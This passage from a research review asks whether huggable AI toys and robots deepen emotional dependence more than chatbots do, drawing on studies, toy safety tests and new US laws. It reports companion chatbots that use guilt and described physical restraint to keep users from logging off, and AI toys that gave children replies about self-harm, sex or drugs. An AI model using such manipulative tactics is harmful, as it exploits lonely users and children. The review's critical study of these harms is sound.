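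A second year-long panel suggests that loneliness and chatbot companionship each increase the other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the study, which followed adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots later, and people who did so tended to become lonelier. If so, dependence would reinforce itself, but an observational panel cannot rule out that something else, such as worsening health, increased both loneliness and chatbot use.

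The panel results seem to conflict with the trials in which chatbots relieved loneliness. Both can be true if each conversation helps for an evening but many such evenings lead to fewer visits to friends. A relief score from a single session would then be a poor predictor of how a person will be doing a year later, and might even suggest improvement when the person will end up worse off.

### A small group of heavy users

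Averages from trials and panels can hide a few people who become very dependent. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for these people in OpenAI's records. They searched more than three million conversations for emotional cues, using automated tools meant to preserve privacy, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. Very heavy users were also more likely to report signs of dependence.

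If a small minority of users account for most of the dependence, a trial of ordinary volunteers will include few of them, and an effect on them might not show up in the group average. A trial that gave half its participants something soft to hold would have the same problem, so researchers would have to recruit either heavy users or a great many people.

The records contain what people typed or said, but not what they did afterwards. Someone who tells ChatGPT that she cannot manage without it may have just spent the evening with her sister. The records can also miss dependence in people who never mention feelings but cannot sleep without a long chat. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the results, although it published an unfavourable finding about heavy use of its product.

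De Freitas describes surveys in which users of Replika, a companion app, rated their AI as closer to them than anyone in their lives except a close family member. Users of ChatGPT, a general assistant, ranked it below every human relationship. Both chatbots converse fluently, so conversation alone does not determine how close people feel. Design may account for the difference, or people who want a close relationship with an AI may choose Replika.

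### What users say about relying on AI

People's own accounts can show what dependence on a chatbot is like and how it develops. Nguyen and colleagues found that users often expressed dependence after they had confided in a companion and it had supported them, as one would expect if relief comes first. Some were unhappy about their dependence. One participant was already lonely, and although the chatbot relieved this, she felt sad to be telling her troubles to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". For another, the chatbot had itself become a source of distress, and she told it, "It feels like you're no longer as invested in our relationship."

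According to a survey that De Freitas cites, 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion by the spring of 2025, and 13% used one daily. A third had at some point chosen an AI over a person for an important or serious conversation. Only 12% said they used AI companions for emotional or mental health support.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied what happens when teenagers' use of chatbots goes wrong. They used keywords and a language model to search 895,600 Reddit posts for those that seemed to come from teenagers and concerned relationships with chatbots. The final collection had 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. The posters described comfort, a chance to explore who they were, and practice for real relationships. They also described losing touch with friends, falling behind at school and being unable to stop.

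The users felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. Some of their distress came from things the companies controlled, such as service interruptions, limits on the chatbot's memory and subscriptions. A teenager may therefore also depend on an app in a practical sense, because leaving it means losing a long shared history that no other app can continue.

These accounts cannot show how common dependence is, because Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts about attachment and distress and instructed the language model to favour quotations about dependence and difficulty stopping. In a test on 1,000 posts, the model was correct about 95% of the time when it labelled a post as a teenager's, but it missed about a quarter of the teenagers' posts. None of the writers' ages could be confirmed.

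Some people who struggle to stop using chatbots want something other than comfort. Petrova (2026), in *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, describes how researchers analysed online forums and identified three types of chatbot addiction. They concluded that each type needs a different approach to recovery, and they traced all three to the chatbot's ability to grant almost any conversational wish immediately. Forum posts, however, seldom establish addiction in the strict sense. It is unclear that a soft body would make much difference to someone who cannot stop because the chatbot will play any part in any story.

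### Measuring dependence on a chatbot

Researchers have responded to such accounts with new questionnaires. For *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, a team in Beijing interviewed 52 people who were emotionally involved with an AI. In one question, they asked people to imagine that their chat history had gone and that the AI no longer remembered them. The team then wrote a 20-item questionnaire and tested it on 673 users in China. The answers fell into four groups:

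- emotional realism, or the feeling that the AI's care is genuine
- separation anxiety
- emotional investment
- romantic intimacy

Separation anxiety is the only part of the questionnaire that corresponds closely to emotional dependence as psychologists usually understand it. A person who enjoys a romance with a chatbot but would not mind losing it could score high on other parts. The balance of topics may also reflect the people interviewed, of whom 45 were women and 35 described their AI as a romantic partner. All were between 18 and 35, so the questionnaire might not suit an 80-year-old widow who treats a robot as a grandchild.

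Other questionnaires cover different parts of the problem. One by Kasturiratna and Hartanto, which the Beijing team reviews, includes social substitution, or using AI in place of other people. This is close to measuring whether the chatbot has crowded out other ways of coping. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) borrowed concepts from addiction research. Salience means that the activity dominates a person's thoughts, tolerance means needing more of it to get the same effect, and withdrawal means feeling bad when it stops.

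Measuring tolerance would be especially useful for studying relief. If users need increasingly long conversations to calm down, a single conversation should soothe them less as the months go by. A dependent person would then get less relief per session than a new user. A study that measured relief and dependence on the same day could therefore find less relief among more dependent users, even if early relief had caused their dependence.

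All these questionnaires rely on self-report, and people who have never gone without their chatbot have to guess how they would feel. A study of touchable robots would also need to change some of the questions. For example, most owners of a robot that cannot speak have no chat history to lose, but they might have trouble sleeping without its weight on the bed.

### Mourning an altered companion

Companies sometimes alter or withdraw a chatbot that people have grown used to. This lets researchers study separation distress that they could not ethically cause in thousands of users themselves. De Freitas summarizes research in which he and his colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after two such changes, when Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app and when OpenAI moved ChatGPT users from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both changes made people angry, but Replika's users wrote with more sadness,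 showed more signs of poor mental health and more often said that the companion they knew had gone. In both groups, people who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner were the most likely to long for its return.

De Freitas and his colleagues also tried to separate mourning from disappointment. They asked Replika users how they would feel about losing their AI companion, or a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. People expected to be about equally disappointed by each loss, but to mourn the AI companion more than the others. They expected only the loss of a beloved pet to be worse. Conversation with a chatbot can apparently be enough to make its loss feel like a bereavement, whereas touching an object regularly, as people do with their cars, evidently is not.

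In the Beijing interviews, 33 of the 52 participants described negative reactions to the AI being unavailable or losing its memory, and 25 described the loss of shared history in terms close to grief. The participants volunteered because they were emotionally involved with an AI, so the proportions would be far lower among users in general. Posts about Replika's change probably overrepresent distressed users too, because people who got over it in a day had little reason to post.

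The grief is good evidence that people can become strongly attached to a machine without touching it. It is weaker evidence of dependence, because a bereaved person can grieve deeply and still sleep, work and turn to friends. No one measured how much each user's companion had comforted them before the change. The users who grieved most may have got the most comfort from their companion, or they may have used it the longest.

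Hwang and colleagues found a sign that a new chatbot can take over some of an old one's role. They surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, then had 110 of them talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants saw it differently from their own companions at first, but their views of the two began to converge from the third week. The more participants saw their own companion as having a mind of its own, the more they tended to see the new chatbot that way too.

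Users may therefore strongly prefer a particular chatbot when a company takes it away, but that preference may weaken within weeks if a similar one replaces it. However, participants in this study still had their own companions, and they were describing how the new chatbot seemed to them, not whether they would want its support in a crisis. A user who has lost a companion might resent a replacement that someone who hasn't lost one would find agreeable.

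### Goodbyes that make it hard to leave

Some companion apps are built in ways that discourage people from leaving. De Freitas describes an audit of how popular companion apps respond when users say goodbye. Chatbots in five of them used emotionally manipulative replies. Some appealed to guilt, as in "I exist solely for you, remember?" Others implied that the user needed permission to go. One chatbot narrated an action as if in a story: "He reached over and grabbed your wrist, preventing you from leaving."

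These tactics kept people talking for longer even in a sample of the general population rather than devoted users, so their effect must not depend entirely on an established bond. Someone who has used a chatbot for only 15 minutes may reply to a plea out of politeness or curiosity, or to argue with it. De Freitas theorizes that such pleas also appeal to the urge to care for others.

The tactics make time spent with a chatbot a poor measure of dependence on its comfort. A user who tries to log off at eleven but stays until half past has used the app for longer, but the extra half hour may not have soothed her. The tactics could also distort comparisons between machines. If a plush toy pleaded with a child not to leave and a chatbot did not, the child might spend longer with the toy because of the pleading, and researchers could wrongly attribute the extra time to its fur.

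The hand on the wrist is only described. It cannot activate the C-tactile fibres that respond to gentle stroking, and the user can close the app at any time. Any effect must come from what the sentence means to the user and the scene it brings to mind.

A chatbot can describe comforting touch, and users who roleplay with one can exchange hugs in writing. It is unclear whether a written hug calms anyone, though research on imagined touch offers some reason to think it could. But people in those studies could draw on memories of being held by someone close to them. A Replika user has never been held by Replika and would have to draw on memories from another relationship.

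Replika's removal of erotic roleplay is the closest thing to an experiment on removing described touch, because erotic scenes consist largely of bodies touching. Replika users reacted to the removal more strongly than ChatGPT users did to a new model. But those who mourned wrote about losing the companion's personality, and many of them considered the companion a partner, which few ChatGPT users do. They may have missed the intimacy, or felt that someone they loved had suddenly begun to refuse them.

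## Talking toys and robots that can be held

A talking plush toy can be hugged, and it can also hold the kind of conversation that makes some people attached to chatbots. If touch adds to dependence, people should become more dependent on these toys than on chatbots they can't hold. But most people who have tested the toys were checking whether they are safe for children, and they have learned far more about what the toys say than about how they affect the people who hold them.

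### Giving an old plush toy a voice

*Deco* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app that creates animated companions from objects people already love. For example, the owner of a plush seal photographs it and describes its history, and the app creates a small animated seal that chats using a language model, remembers conversations and keeps a diary of its own adventures. When the owner points the phone's camera at the real seal, speech bubbles appear beside it on the screen. If the camera detects a hand stroking the seal, the phone vibrates and the character responds. The plush toy contains no electronics, so it feels the same as it always has.

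In a laboratory study, 25 adults spent 25 to 30 minutes with Deco and about as long with a purely digital companion. All had been attached to their object for at least six months. Both companions used the same language model and memory system, but for the digital one, participants chose an avatar and wrote a backstory. On average, they rated their emotional bond at 5.8 out of 7 with Deco and 3.4 with the digital companion, and all but one preferred Deco.

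Touch may have had little to do with this difference. Participants sent each companion only about eight messages, so the high score for Deco probably reflects the bond they already had with the object. Twelve people based their digital companion on real memories of the object and still felt closer to Deco, which suggests the memories alone do not explain the gap. But Deco also had the object's appearance, the camera feature and two days of ready-made diary entries. To isolate touch, researchers could give everyone Deco and put half of the objects behind glass, where their owners could see but not hold them.

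One participant chose a blanket, which they loved mainly for its comfort. They could write only three sentences of backstory for it, and they were the only person who preferred the digital companion. This is only one case, but it may mean that a character with a story matters more to this kind of bond than something soft to hold.

Seventeen of the participants then used Deco in daily life for a week. Their average well-being rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a six-point scale, and their loneliness hardly changed. The study had no comparison group, so the app may not have caused the rise.

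Twelve of the 17 said that the app had changed how they saw or treated the physical object. One woman wanted to touch her plush toy more than ever. If conversation makes people both hug a toy more and depend on it more, hugging and dependence would be linked even if hugging did not cause dependence.

Jiang and colleagues did not measure dependence, but some participants' reactions hint at it. Several asked for more time before they had to uninstall the app, and one wondered what she would do if her companion disappeared. Another felt guilty when she saw her plush toy alone on the bed. She told herself it was only an object, but then its diary read "she didn't come find me today". Some companion apps also appeal to guilt, but closing the app puts a chatbot out of sight, while the plush toy stays on the bed.

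The physical object could also make losing the companion easier to bear, because its owner would still have something to hold. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an app could end with the character "returning to" its physical body instead of vanishing, but they have not tested whether this helps.

People can also become attached to a particular object that does not talk. Before building Deco, Jiang and colleagues interviewed nine people about objects they cherished, and five were attached to their particular one. So an owner's refusal to accept an identical replacement for a talking toy does not show that conversation created the bond.

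### How a plush toy detects a hug

Deco needs a camera to detect stroking, but other toys have touch sensors built in. In *Design and Embedded Validation of Compact ML Models for Affective Touch Classification*, Vališevskis, Okss and colleagues (2026) built soft toys with sensors under the fabric that react electrically to a nearby hand. These sensors cover places such as the ears, back and belly, and another sensor registers movement. The toy records 11 signals from all the sensors 100 times a second.

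Every half second, a small program examines the last 2.5 seconds of each signal. It calculates six numbers per signal, such as the average, the highest value and how sharply the signal fluctuates. This gives 66 numbers, x₁ to x₆₆, from which the program calculates a score for each gesture it knows:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₆x₆₆

The program learns a constant b and weights w for each gesture from labelled recordings, then picks the gesture with the highest score. The ten options include a stroke on the head, a pull on the tail, a firm hug against the body and no touch.

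Vališevskis and colleagues recorded 25 children, teenagers and adults performing gestures on request, and always tested the program on someone whose recordings had not been used to train it. On average, it identified 91% of the samples correctly. It runs in 1.4 milliseconds on the toy's own chip, so the toy does not have to send anything over the internet.

The program recognized 92% of the 74 samples of firm hugs and mistook about 13 of nearly 4,200 samples of other gestures for hugs. That error rate is only 0.3%, but at two decisions a second, the program would falsely detect about 22 hugs in an hour of continuous handling. It would probably do worse in a home, because people hug a toy differently when no experimenter has asked them to.

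A hug is also an unreliable sign of distress, because a child may squeeze a toy when she is frightened or when she is delighted. Vališevskis and colleagues do not claim to detect what a person feels. A toy with a microphone could combine the squeeze with what the child says, such as that she had a bad dream. It could then speak softly, suggest that she fetch a parent, or ask more questions to keep her talking. Questions might hold her attention longest, but they could also keep her from going to her parents.

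Deco checks what users write for signs of distress and is supposed to respond more gently when it finds them, but this did not always work. When one woman mentioned feeling dizzy, her companion sounded low too, and she spent the conversation comforting it. She began to hide bad feelings from it. Jiang and colleagues recommend that companions comfort people without appearing to share their distress.

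Touch sensors could also help researchers study attachment. If a toy recorded when its owner hugged it, researchers could compare those times with upsetting events in the owner's day to see whether the owner seeks the toy out under threat. Owners would have to consent to the recording, since it is very private.

### What tests of AI toys have found

Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews media for children, tested three AI toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, using accounts set to ages 6 to 13. It concluded that the toys create emotional attachment by design. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that such toys may tell children they "love" them, remember past conversations and ask about their daily lives.

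These features resemble those that De Freitas expects to strengthen attachment to chatbots. But tests of a toy's replies cannot show how attached children become, and the published conclusions do not separate the effect of a toy's soft body from the effect of its conversation.

The tests give more direct evidence about safety in a crisis. Education Week reports that 27% of the toys' responses were unsuitable for children, including some about self-harm or drugs. The figure could be lower in ordinary play if testers steered the conversations toward risky subjects. GeekRadar's *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026) describes tests of seven toys by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. In some conversations, the toys discussed sex or gave advice about dangerous household items. A child who turned to one of these toys when upset could get a harmful answer even if hugging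 it was soothing.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge watched young children play with AI toys. According to CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), the toys could support language development, but they misunderstood children and reacted inappropriately to their emotions. In one example from Techno-Science's *The impact of using AI-powered toys on our children's brains*, a five-year-old said "I love you" to a toy called Gabbo, and it answered with a standard message about following the rules for its use.

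A toy that answers affection like this is a poor source of comfort, but it might still make a child dependent. Feeney's work on couples suggests that people cling more when a partner dismisses their needs. It is unclear whether this applies to a child and a toy, since the child may lose interest instead.

Some children dislike the combination of a soft body and artificial intelligence. GeekWire's *Kids go from curious to frustrated playing with AI stuffed toys* describes a University of Washington study in which children found a plush toy with signs of intelligence "both interesting and disturbing". Adding conversation could therefore make a toy less comforting to hold. One of the researchers warned that such toys could manipulate children into attachment, though this was not a finding of the study.

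*So You're Buying Your Kids AI Toys for Christmas*, by Neural Horizons, reports that a mother removed Grem's voice box before giving the toy to her children. They talked to the silent toy, made up games with it and moved on when they got bored. This anecdote shows that the children could enjoy the toy without its voice, but not that the voice would have made them dependent, because they never lived with the talking version. A proper experiment would randomly assign families the talking or the silent version.

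Neither Jiang and colleagues' study of Deco nor these reports on toys measure the effects of touch and conversation separately. They also do not follow children long enough to show whether the children most comforted by a toy are the ones who later struggle without it.

This question is more pressing for young children. In CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says magical thinking is normal and healthy in children of five and under. A child who believes a plush rabbit is alive may take its talk of love literally. Common Sense Media advises against AI toys for this age group and urges caution up to age 12. In the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, the researchers recommend limiting how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them.

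In a survey described in Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box*, most parents did not want a toy to be a friend, but nearly one in five did. Some families may therefore see the closeness that worries researchers as a benefit.

### Advertising stress relief

Makers of comfort robots advertise relief more readily than they discuss dependence. On LOVOT's website, GROOVE X promises "15 minutes together, less stress". The company cites its joint study with Shiseido, in which women's cortisol fell after 15 minutes with the robot.

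The study by Imamura and colleagues did not show that touch caused the fall in cortisol, so it supports a weaker claim than the website's. Cortisol is part of the body's response to stress, although the website calls it one of the causes.

GROOVE X also advertises that owners have more oxytocin, "the bonding hormone". Elsewhere on its website, the company acknowledges that this finding comes from an observational study, so the robot may not be the cause.

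GROOVE X presents lasting relationships as a selling point. It says its robot satisfies the wish "to nurture and feel needed" and advertises the share of customers who still have a contract after about three years. That figure does not measure how owners would cope without the robot, which the company could find out by asking those whose robots are away for repair.

### Laws on companion chatbots and AI toys

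Two American states have passed temporary bans on the sale of many talking toys. According to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), California's ban became law on 10 September 2026. It prohibits making or selling toys that contain a companion chatbot until 1 January 2031, and Senator Steve Padilla's office says it applies to toys for children under 16. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year ban on 24 November, GeekRadar reports. It starts on 22 February 2027 and covers toys for children aged 12 or younger. *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026) quotes Hochul's warning that chatbots in toys could "manipulate" children's feelings.

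The New York State Senate defines an AI companion as software that simulates a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted about feelings, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. New York's ban applies only if the software does all three. A plush toy that chats but stores nothing from one day to the next would apparently remain legal. So would a robot such as LOVOT, which cannot talk, even if its maker sold it as a toy.

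Lawmakers have thus treated conversation and memory as the danger, rather than a machine's soft body. This is reasonable given how deeply some people grieve for chatbots they have never touched. But the law would not cover dependence that comes mainly from touch, such as being unable to sleep without a warm robot.

A second New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and restricts what AI companions may do with users under 18. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) lists "building emotional dependency" among the banned features. The law itself, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does not use that phrase. It bans features that could encourage dependence, including:

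- claiming a personal relationship with the user
- making emotional appeals
- asking about the user's feelings without being prompted
- encouraging the user to withdraw from other people
- using personal information that the user shared more than 12 hours earlier

A companion that begged a teenager not to log off would probably break this law. The law covers AI systems that communicate by sound as well as in writing, so it could also apply to a talking plush toy. The law also lets the state's attorney general ban other features that simulate companionship. Those might one day include purring when a child hugs the toy, though the law does not mention physical contact.

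New York's toy ban, a separate act with the same title (New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026)), does not mention touch or emotional dependence. Neither New York act requires companies to give notice before they end a service. The operative provisions of California's toy ban, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867*, don't require this either.

The lack of a notice requirement could matter more once the bans begin. The bans restrict sales but let families keep the toys they already own. If a company loses its market and shuts down its servers, a child's toy could suddenly stop talking. Jiang and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by giving participants extra time with Deco and helping them save their chats and diaries.

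Adults have less protection, although the studies of people living with robots suggest that some become attached too. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires AI companions in New York to tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. This is unlikely to prevent attachment, since 16 of the 17 participants who spent a week with Deco experienced their companion as alive even though they knew it was an AI.

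Both states also require companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding when users mention suicide or self-harm, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1701* (2026) and the California Legislature. These rules address emergencies, but someone can depend heavily on a companion without mentioning self-harm.

California comes closest to regulating heavy use. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that child-safety laws signed in September include limits on chatbot sessions. A limit might help a child who talks to a chatbot all night, but it would do less for one who uses it for ten minutes a day and cannot settle without it.

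Most of the legislative activity is in the states. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* mentions a federal bill on AI toys and a Maryland bill that failed. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Congress has done little to regulate AI.

Critics of the toy bans argue that the bans postpone difficult questions. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* points out that lawmakers will still have to decide how to regulate these toys when the ban expires. The Toy Association, which represents manufacturers, wants research on the products instead of a moratorium, GeekRadar reports. An early version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, combined the ban with a study by several state agencies. The version that became law keeps the five-year ban but drops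 the study.

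## Where the comparison with human touch holds and where it fails

Nobody has measured how much a soft body adds to dependence on a talking machine, so any estimate has to draw on other research. The largest set of evidence concerns touch between people. How much of it applies to machines depends on how their touch differs from a person's.

### Who is touching and how it feels

Women respond differently to touch from a partner and from a stranger. Handlin, Novembre and colleagues (2023), in *Human endogenous oxytocin and its neural correlates show adaptive responses*, scanned women's brains while their male partner and a male stranger took turns stroking their arm and palm. The stranger's touch felt less pleasant and raised cortisol more. Oxytocin rose when the partner went first, but the women responded less to his touch if the stranger had gone before him.

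Touch from familiar people had no such advantage over touch from strangers in the pooled studies by Packheiser and colleagues, but most of those strangers were health professionals, who are expected to touch people. A new robot that hugs its owner may be more like the unfamiliar man in the scanner study, whose caress few women would expect. If so, the robot should relieve less stress than a partner at first, which would lower the risk that relief leads to dependence. There is moderate evidence for the effect on relief and no evidence on dependence.

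Machines come closer to people in how their touch feels. According to *Feel-Good Requirements*, C-tactile fibres respond best to soft, light strokes at 1 to 10 centimetres per second, which a motor can easily produce. In *CT-optimized skin stroking delivered by hand or robot is comparable* (Triscoli, Olausson and colleagues, 2013), an experimenter and a robot stroked 31 people's forearms with identical brushes. On a scale from −10 to 10, people who did not know which was stroking them rated the slow strokes 3.5 by hand and 3.0 by robot, a difference that could be due to chance. When they knew, they rated both 2.8.

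Hasenack, Keizer and colleagues (2025), in *Modulation of the post-auricular reflex in response to social and CT-optimal touch*, found a tiny preference for human touch. Their 43 participants rated an experimenter's finger 571 and a robot's foam tip 553 on a 1,000-point scale. The difference could come from participants having seen the robot when they came in, or from warmth or pressure, which the experiment did not control.

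Better materials should make a robot more soothing, and so increase any dependence that comes from relief. There is fairly good evidence that a machine's stroke can feel nearly as pleasant as a person's. But the strokes tested lasted only seconds, and the machine stroked the person, whereas owners of PARO and LOVOT mostly stroke the robot.

### Consent

A person can refuse a hug, but a robot accepts every one, so its owner never has to risk refusal or find another way to calm down. Judging from studies of people, this should raise dependence, but no experiment has compared robots that always accept a hug with robots that sometimes refuse.

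When the robot starts the touch, the person's consent matters too. *The persuasive power of robot touch* describes an experiment in which a robot touched people in a hospital bed, sometimes after announcing it. The announcement made people more aroused and more likely to reject the touch. A polite warning may therefore reduce the relief people get from the touch, at least when the robot looks mechanical.

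People can consent to a hug more easily than to a relationship. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, 2025) questions whether people can give informed consent to robots that imitate human behaviour, because a robot's smile or hesitation can trigger their social instincts. If so, telling buyers that a robot has no feelings will do little to protect them. The paper makes a legal and ethical argument and does not show how much dependence these instincts cause.

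### Selectivity and reciprocity

Unlike a husband, a robot can be replaced with an identical one that has the old one's memory copied into it. This should make losing a robot less harmful, provided the owner accepts the copy. Khan and Blagrove argue that a replacement no longer helps once the owner is attached to a particular robot, because the attachment rests on their history with it. Some AIBO owners paid for repairs, which suggests that some people feel this way, but no controlled study has offered owners a copy. An owner who would accept any robot of the same model could still depend on having one.

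Time spent together is a poor guide to which attachment a person will prefer. Khan and Blagrove point out that in the first long-term study of how infants form attachments, the person an infant preferred was not reliably the one who did most of the daily care. Someone may therefore care less about a robot they use for hours a day than about one they pick up only at bedtime.

Comfort between people usually goes both ways, and giving touch can soothe the giver. In *Hedonic and autonomic responses in promoting affective touch*, women became less anxious when they stroked their partner for 36 seconds, though men did not. Stroking a robot might work similarly. In *Mapping Embodied Affective Touch Strategies on a Humanoid Robot*, Ren, Eldardeer and colleagues (2026) asked people to express emotions such as love, anger and gratitude by touching a robot that did not touch them back. The 30 people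 in the analysis felt closer to the robot afterwards. However, every participant touched it, so they may have felt closer just because they had got used to it.

A robot's lack of needs should make people more dependent on it, and simulated needs may increase that dependence further. Purrble, a small furry robot, has a simulated heartbeat that starts fast and slows as someone strokes it. In a trial reported in *A socially assistive robot to support mental wellbeing in LGBTQ+ young people* (Williams, Rhodes and colleagues, 2026), some participants felt guilty about not using Purrble, and the researchers told them they could switch it off. Their guilt fits De Freitas's idea that machines can exploit the urge to care for others, even though Purrble cannot talk. However, the guilt is only weak evidence that they needed the robot.

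### Constant availability

Hwang and colleagues note that AI companions are available around the clock at little or no cost, and that users need not worry about annoying them. A robot on the bed is just as easy to reach. Relief learning implies that this easy access should increase dependence, because every bad evening is another chance to learn that the robot helps, whereas Feeney's dependency paradox implies that it should reduce it.

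*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) adds that these relationships have no natural endpoint. A user may want to carry on every evening and also wish that they wanted to stop. But in *Feasibility, Perceived Impact, and Acceptability of a Socially Assistive Robot*, about a third of highly anxious students had disengaged from the study by its fourth week, while the rest kept using the robot, Purrble, at a steady rate. Constant availability evidently does not make everyone a heavy user, and without a trial that varies availability, it is uncertain whether it increases or reduces dependence.

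### Withdrawal by a company

Human partners leave and die, but a company can end thousands of relationships on the same day. Khan and Blagrove observe that no illness or gradual loss of contact precedes such a loss, and that there is no chance of reunion. Users may also hide their grief because other people may not take it seriously.

How a relationship ends seems to affect whether people find closure. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed posts from five Reddit communities about losing an AI companion. Users who had ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure, while those who thought a company's change was reversible tended to get stuck trying to fix it. But people who chose to leave may have been readier to do so, so giving users a choice would not necessarily produce the same closure.

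Withdrawal mainly makes existing dependence more harmful. It could also increase dependence if frequent changes make comfort unreliable and people cling more as a result. There is good evidence that losing a chatbot distresses some users, but much less evidence about losing a robot.

A robot that only offers touch can be safer in this respect than a chatbot. In *A Socially Assistive Robot for Outpatient Eating Disorder Waiting‐List Support*, Chubinidze, Li and colleagues (2026) describe Purrble as having no artificial intelligence and no internet connection, so its maker cannot change its personality overnight. For machines that store a shared history, Khan and Blagrove suggest using the European Union's right to data portability, which could let users take that history to another company. This might preserve a companion's memories, but an owner who needs the robot's particular warmth and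 weight on the bed would still have to find another robot.

### What "bounds" can mean

Research on human touch suggests a rough range for stress relief, not a strict upper limit. In the pooled studies, the average benefit of robots and objects was about 0.2 to 0.9 standard deviations, allowing for uncertainty, and the average benefit of human touch falls within that range. Buyers would have good reason to doubt a company's claim that its robot reduced stress by two standard deviations.

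Even this range is rough, because it describes the average of past experiments and a new robot could do better or worse. It also covers the benefit of a short course of touch, not the total relief someone gets over a year. Suppose a robot's hug gives 60% as much relief as a partner's, but the robot is available for twice as many hugs. If every hug counts equally, the robot provides 20% more relief in total.

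The human studies set no ceiling on dependence, because a smaller stress response and distress at a robot's absence are different outcomes. A man who gets only slight relief from his robot may depend on it heavily because he has nobody else, while a woman who finds hers very soothing may hardly miss it. Dependence also has causes other than relief. The total effect of touch can be written as

effect of touch on dependence = (a × b) + effect through other routes

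where a is the effect of touch on relief and b is the effect of relief on dependence. (Here a is no longer the constant in the earlier equation for later dependence.) The other routes include seeing the robot as alive, feeling that it needs care, and getting used to sleeping beside it. Experiments on human touch help estimate a, but they say little about b or the other routes. Some of those routes could even reduce dependence, for example if a child who cuddles a toy talks to it less.

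### An illustration with made-up numbers

Suppose touch increases relief by 0.4 standard deviations, so a = 0.4. This is within the range above and close to the result of the Purrble trial, where difficulties in managing emotions ended up about 0.4 standard deviations lower in the group with the robot. For touch to increase dependence by 0.2 standard deviations through relief, b would have to be 0.5 (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). If b were only 0.1, the increase would be 0.04 standard deviations, too small for most studies to detect.

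A value of 0.5 is high. In the two PARO experiments, pain relief correlated only 0.37 and 0.5 with wanting to meet the robot again. Relief would probably predict dependence months later less well, so the part of dependence that arises through relief may be smaller than 0.2.

The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- **No unmeasured common cause of relief and dependence.** Suppose loneliness has a correlation of 0.5 with both, and relief has no effect on dependence. Relief and dependence will still have a correlation of 0.25, and a researcher who mistook this for b would report an effect of 0.1 that does not exist.
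- **The right order.** Relief must come before dependence.
- **A straight-line effect.** Each extra unit of relief must add the same amount of dependence, whether or not the person can touch the machine.
- **Similar people.** Suppose a and b are both 0.8 in half of the owners, while in the other half a is 0 and b is 0.2. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.5, but the average effect through relief is 0.32 rather than 0.2, because the people who get the most relief are also those in whom relief leads to dependence.

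Randomly assigning touch does not eliminate common causes, because researchers do not randomly assign how much relief people feel. Adjusting for loneliness and attachment anxiety would help, but researchers can never be sure they have measured every common cause.

If these assumptions held, a × b could not be larger than a. Without a common cause, b is the correlation between relief and dependence among people in the same group, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. Touch that increased relief by 0.4 could then add at most 0.4 to dependence through relief. This is the closest research on relief can come to a bound, and it applies only to the route through relief.

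### The missing trial

To find out what touch adds, researchers could give four groups of adults nearly identical plush robots for six months. Two groups could hold their robots, while the other two would keep theirs in clear cases. In each pair, one group's robots would converse and the other's would make only wordless sounds. The table gives invented dependence scores, in standard deviations above the group with neither touch nor conversation.

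| | No conversation | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **No touch** | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Touch** | 0.1 | 0.6 |

In this example, touch adds 0.3 to dependence on a talking robot and 0.1 to dependence on a wordless one. The first figure is the dependence that touch adds beyond what conversation already produces. The difference between the two figures, 0.2, is called an interaction. It is the amount by which the combined effect of touch and conversation exceeds the sum of their separate effects.

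Before handing out the robots, the researchers would measure loneliness, attachment anxiety, receptivity to touch, sleep and other sources of comfort. They would measure relief in the second and third weeks by asking people how upset they felt before and after turning to the robot, and by testing each person's stress response with and without it. They would measure dependence after three and six months, using a questionnaire that does not overlap with the one for relief. The robot would record when people used it, which Purrble cannot do.

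Researchers have carried out parts of this design. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to three weeks of either using Replika or doing an activity without AI. It also tested whether seeing the chatbot as human helped explain its social effects. The missing trial would test the role of relief in much the same way.

The Purrble trial comes closest to the touch half of the design. Williams and colleagues randomly assigned 153 LGBTQ+ young people who had thoughts of self-harm to safety planning with or without the robot, and followed them for 13 weeks. Those with the robot had fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression at the end, but the trial found no overall effect on self-harm. It did not compare Purrble with an ordinary soft toy, and dependence was not among its main outcomes.

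### How many people it would take

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists. To compare two groups, they need about

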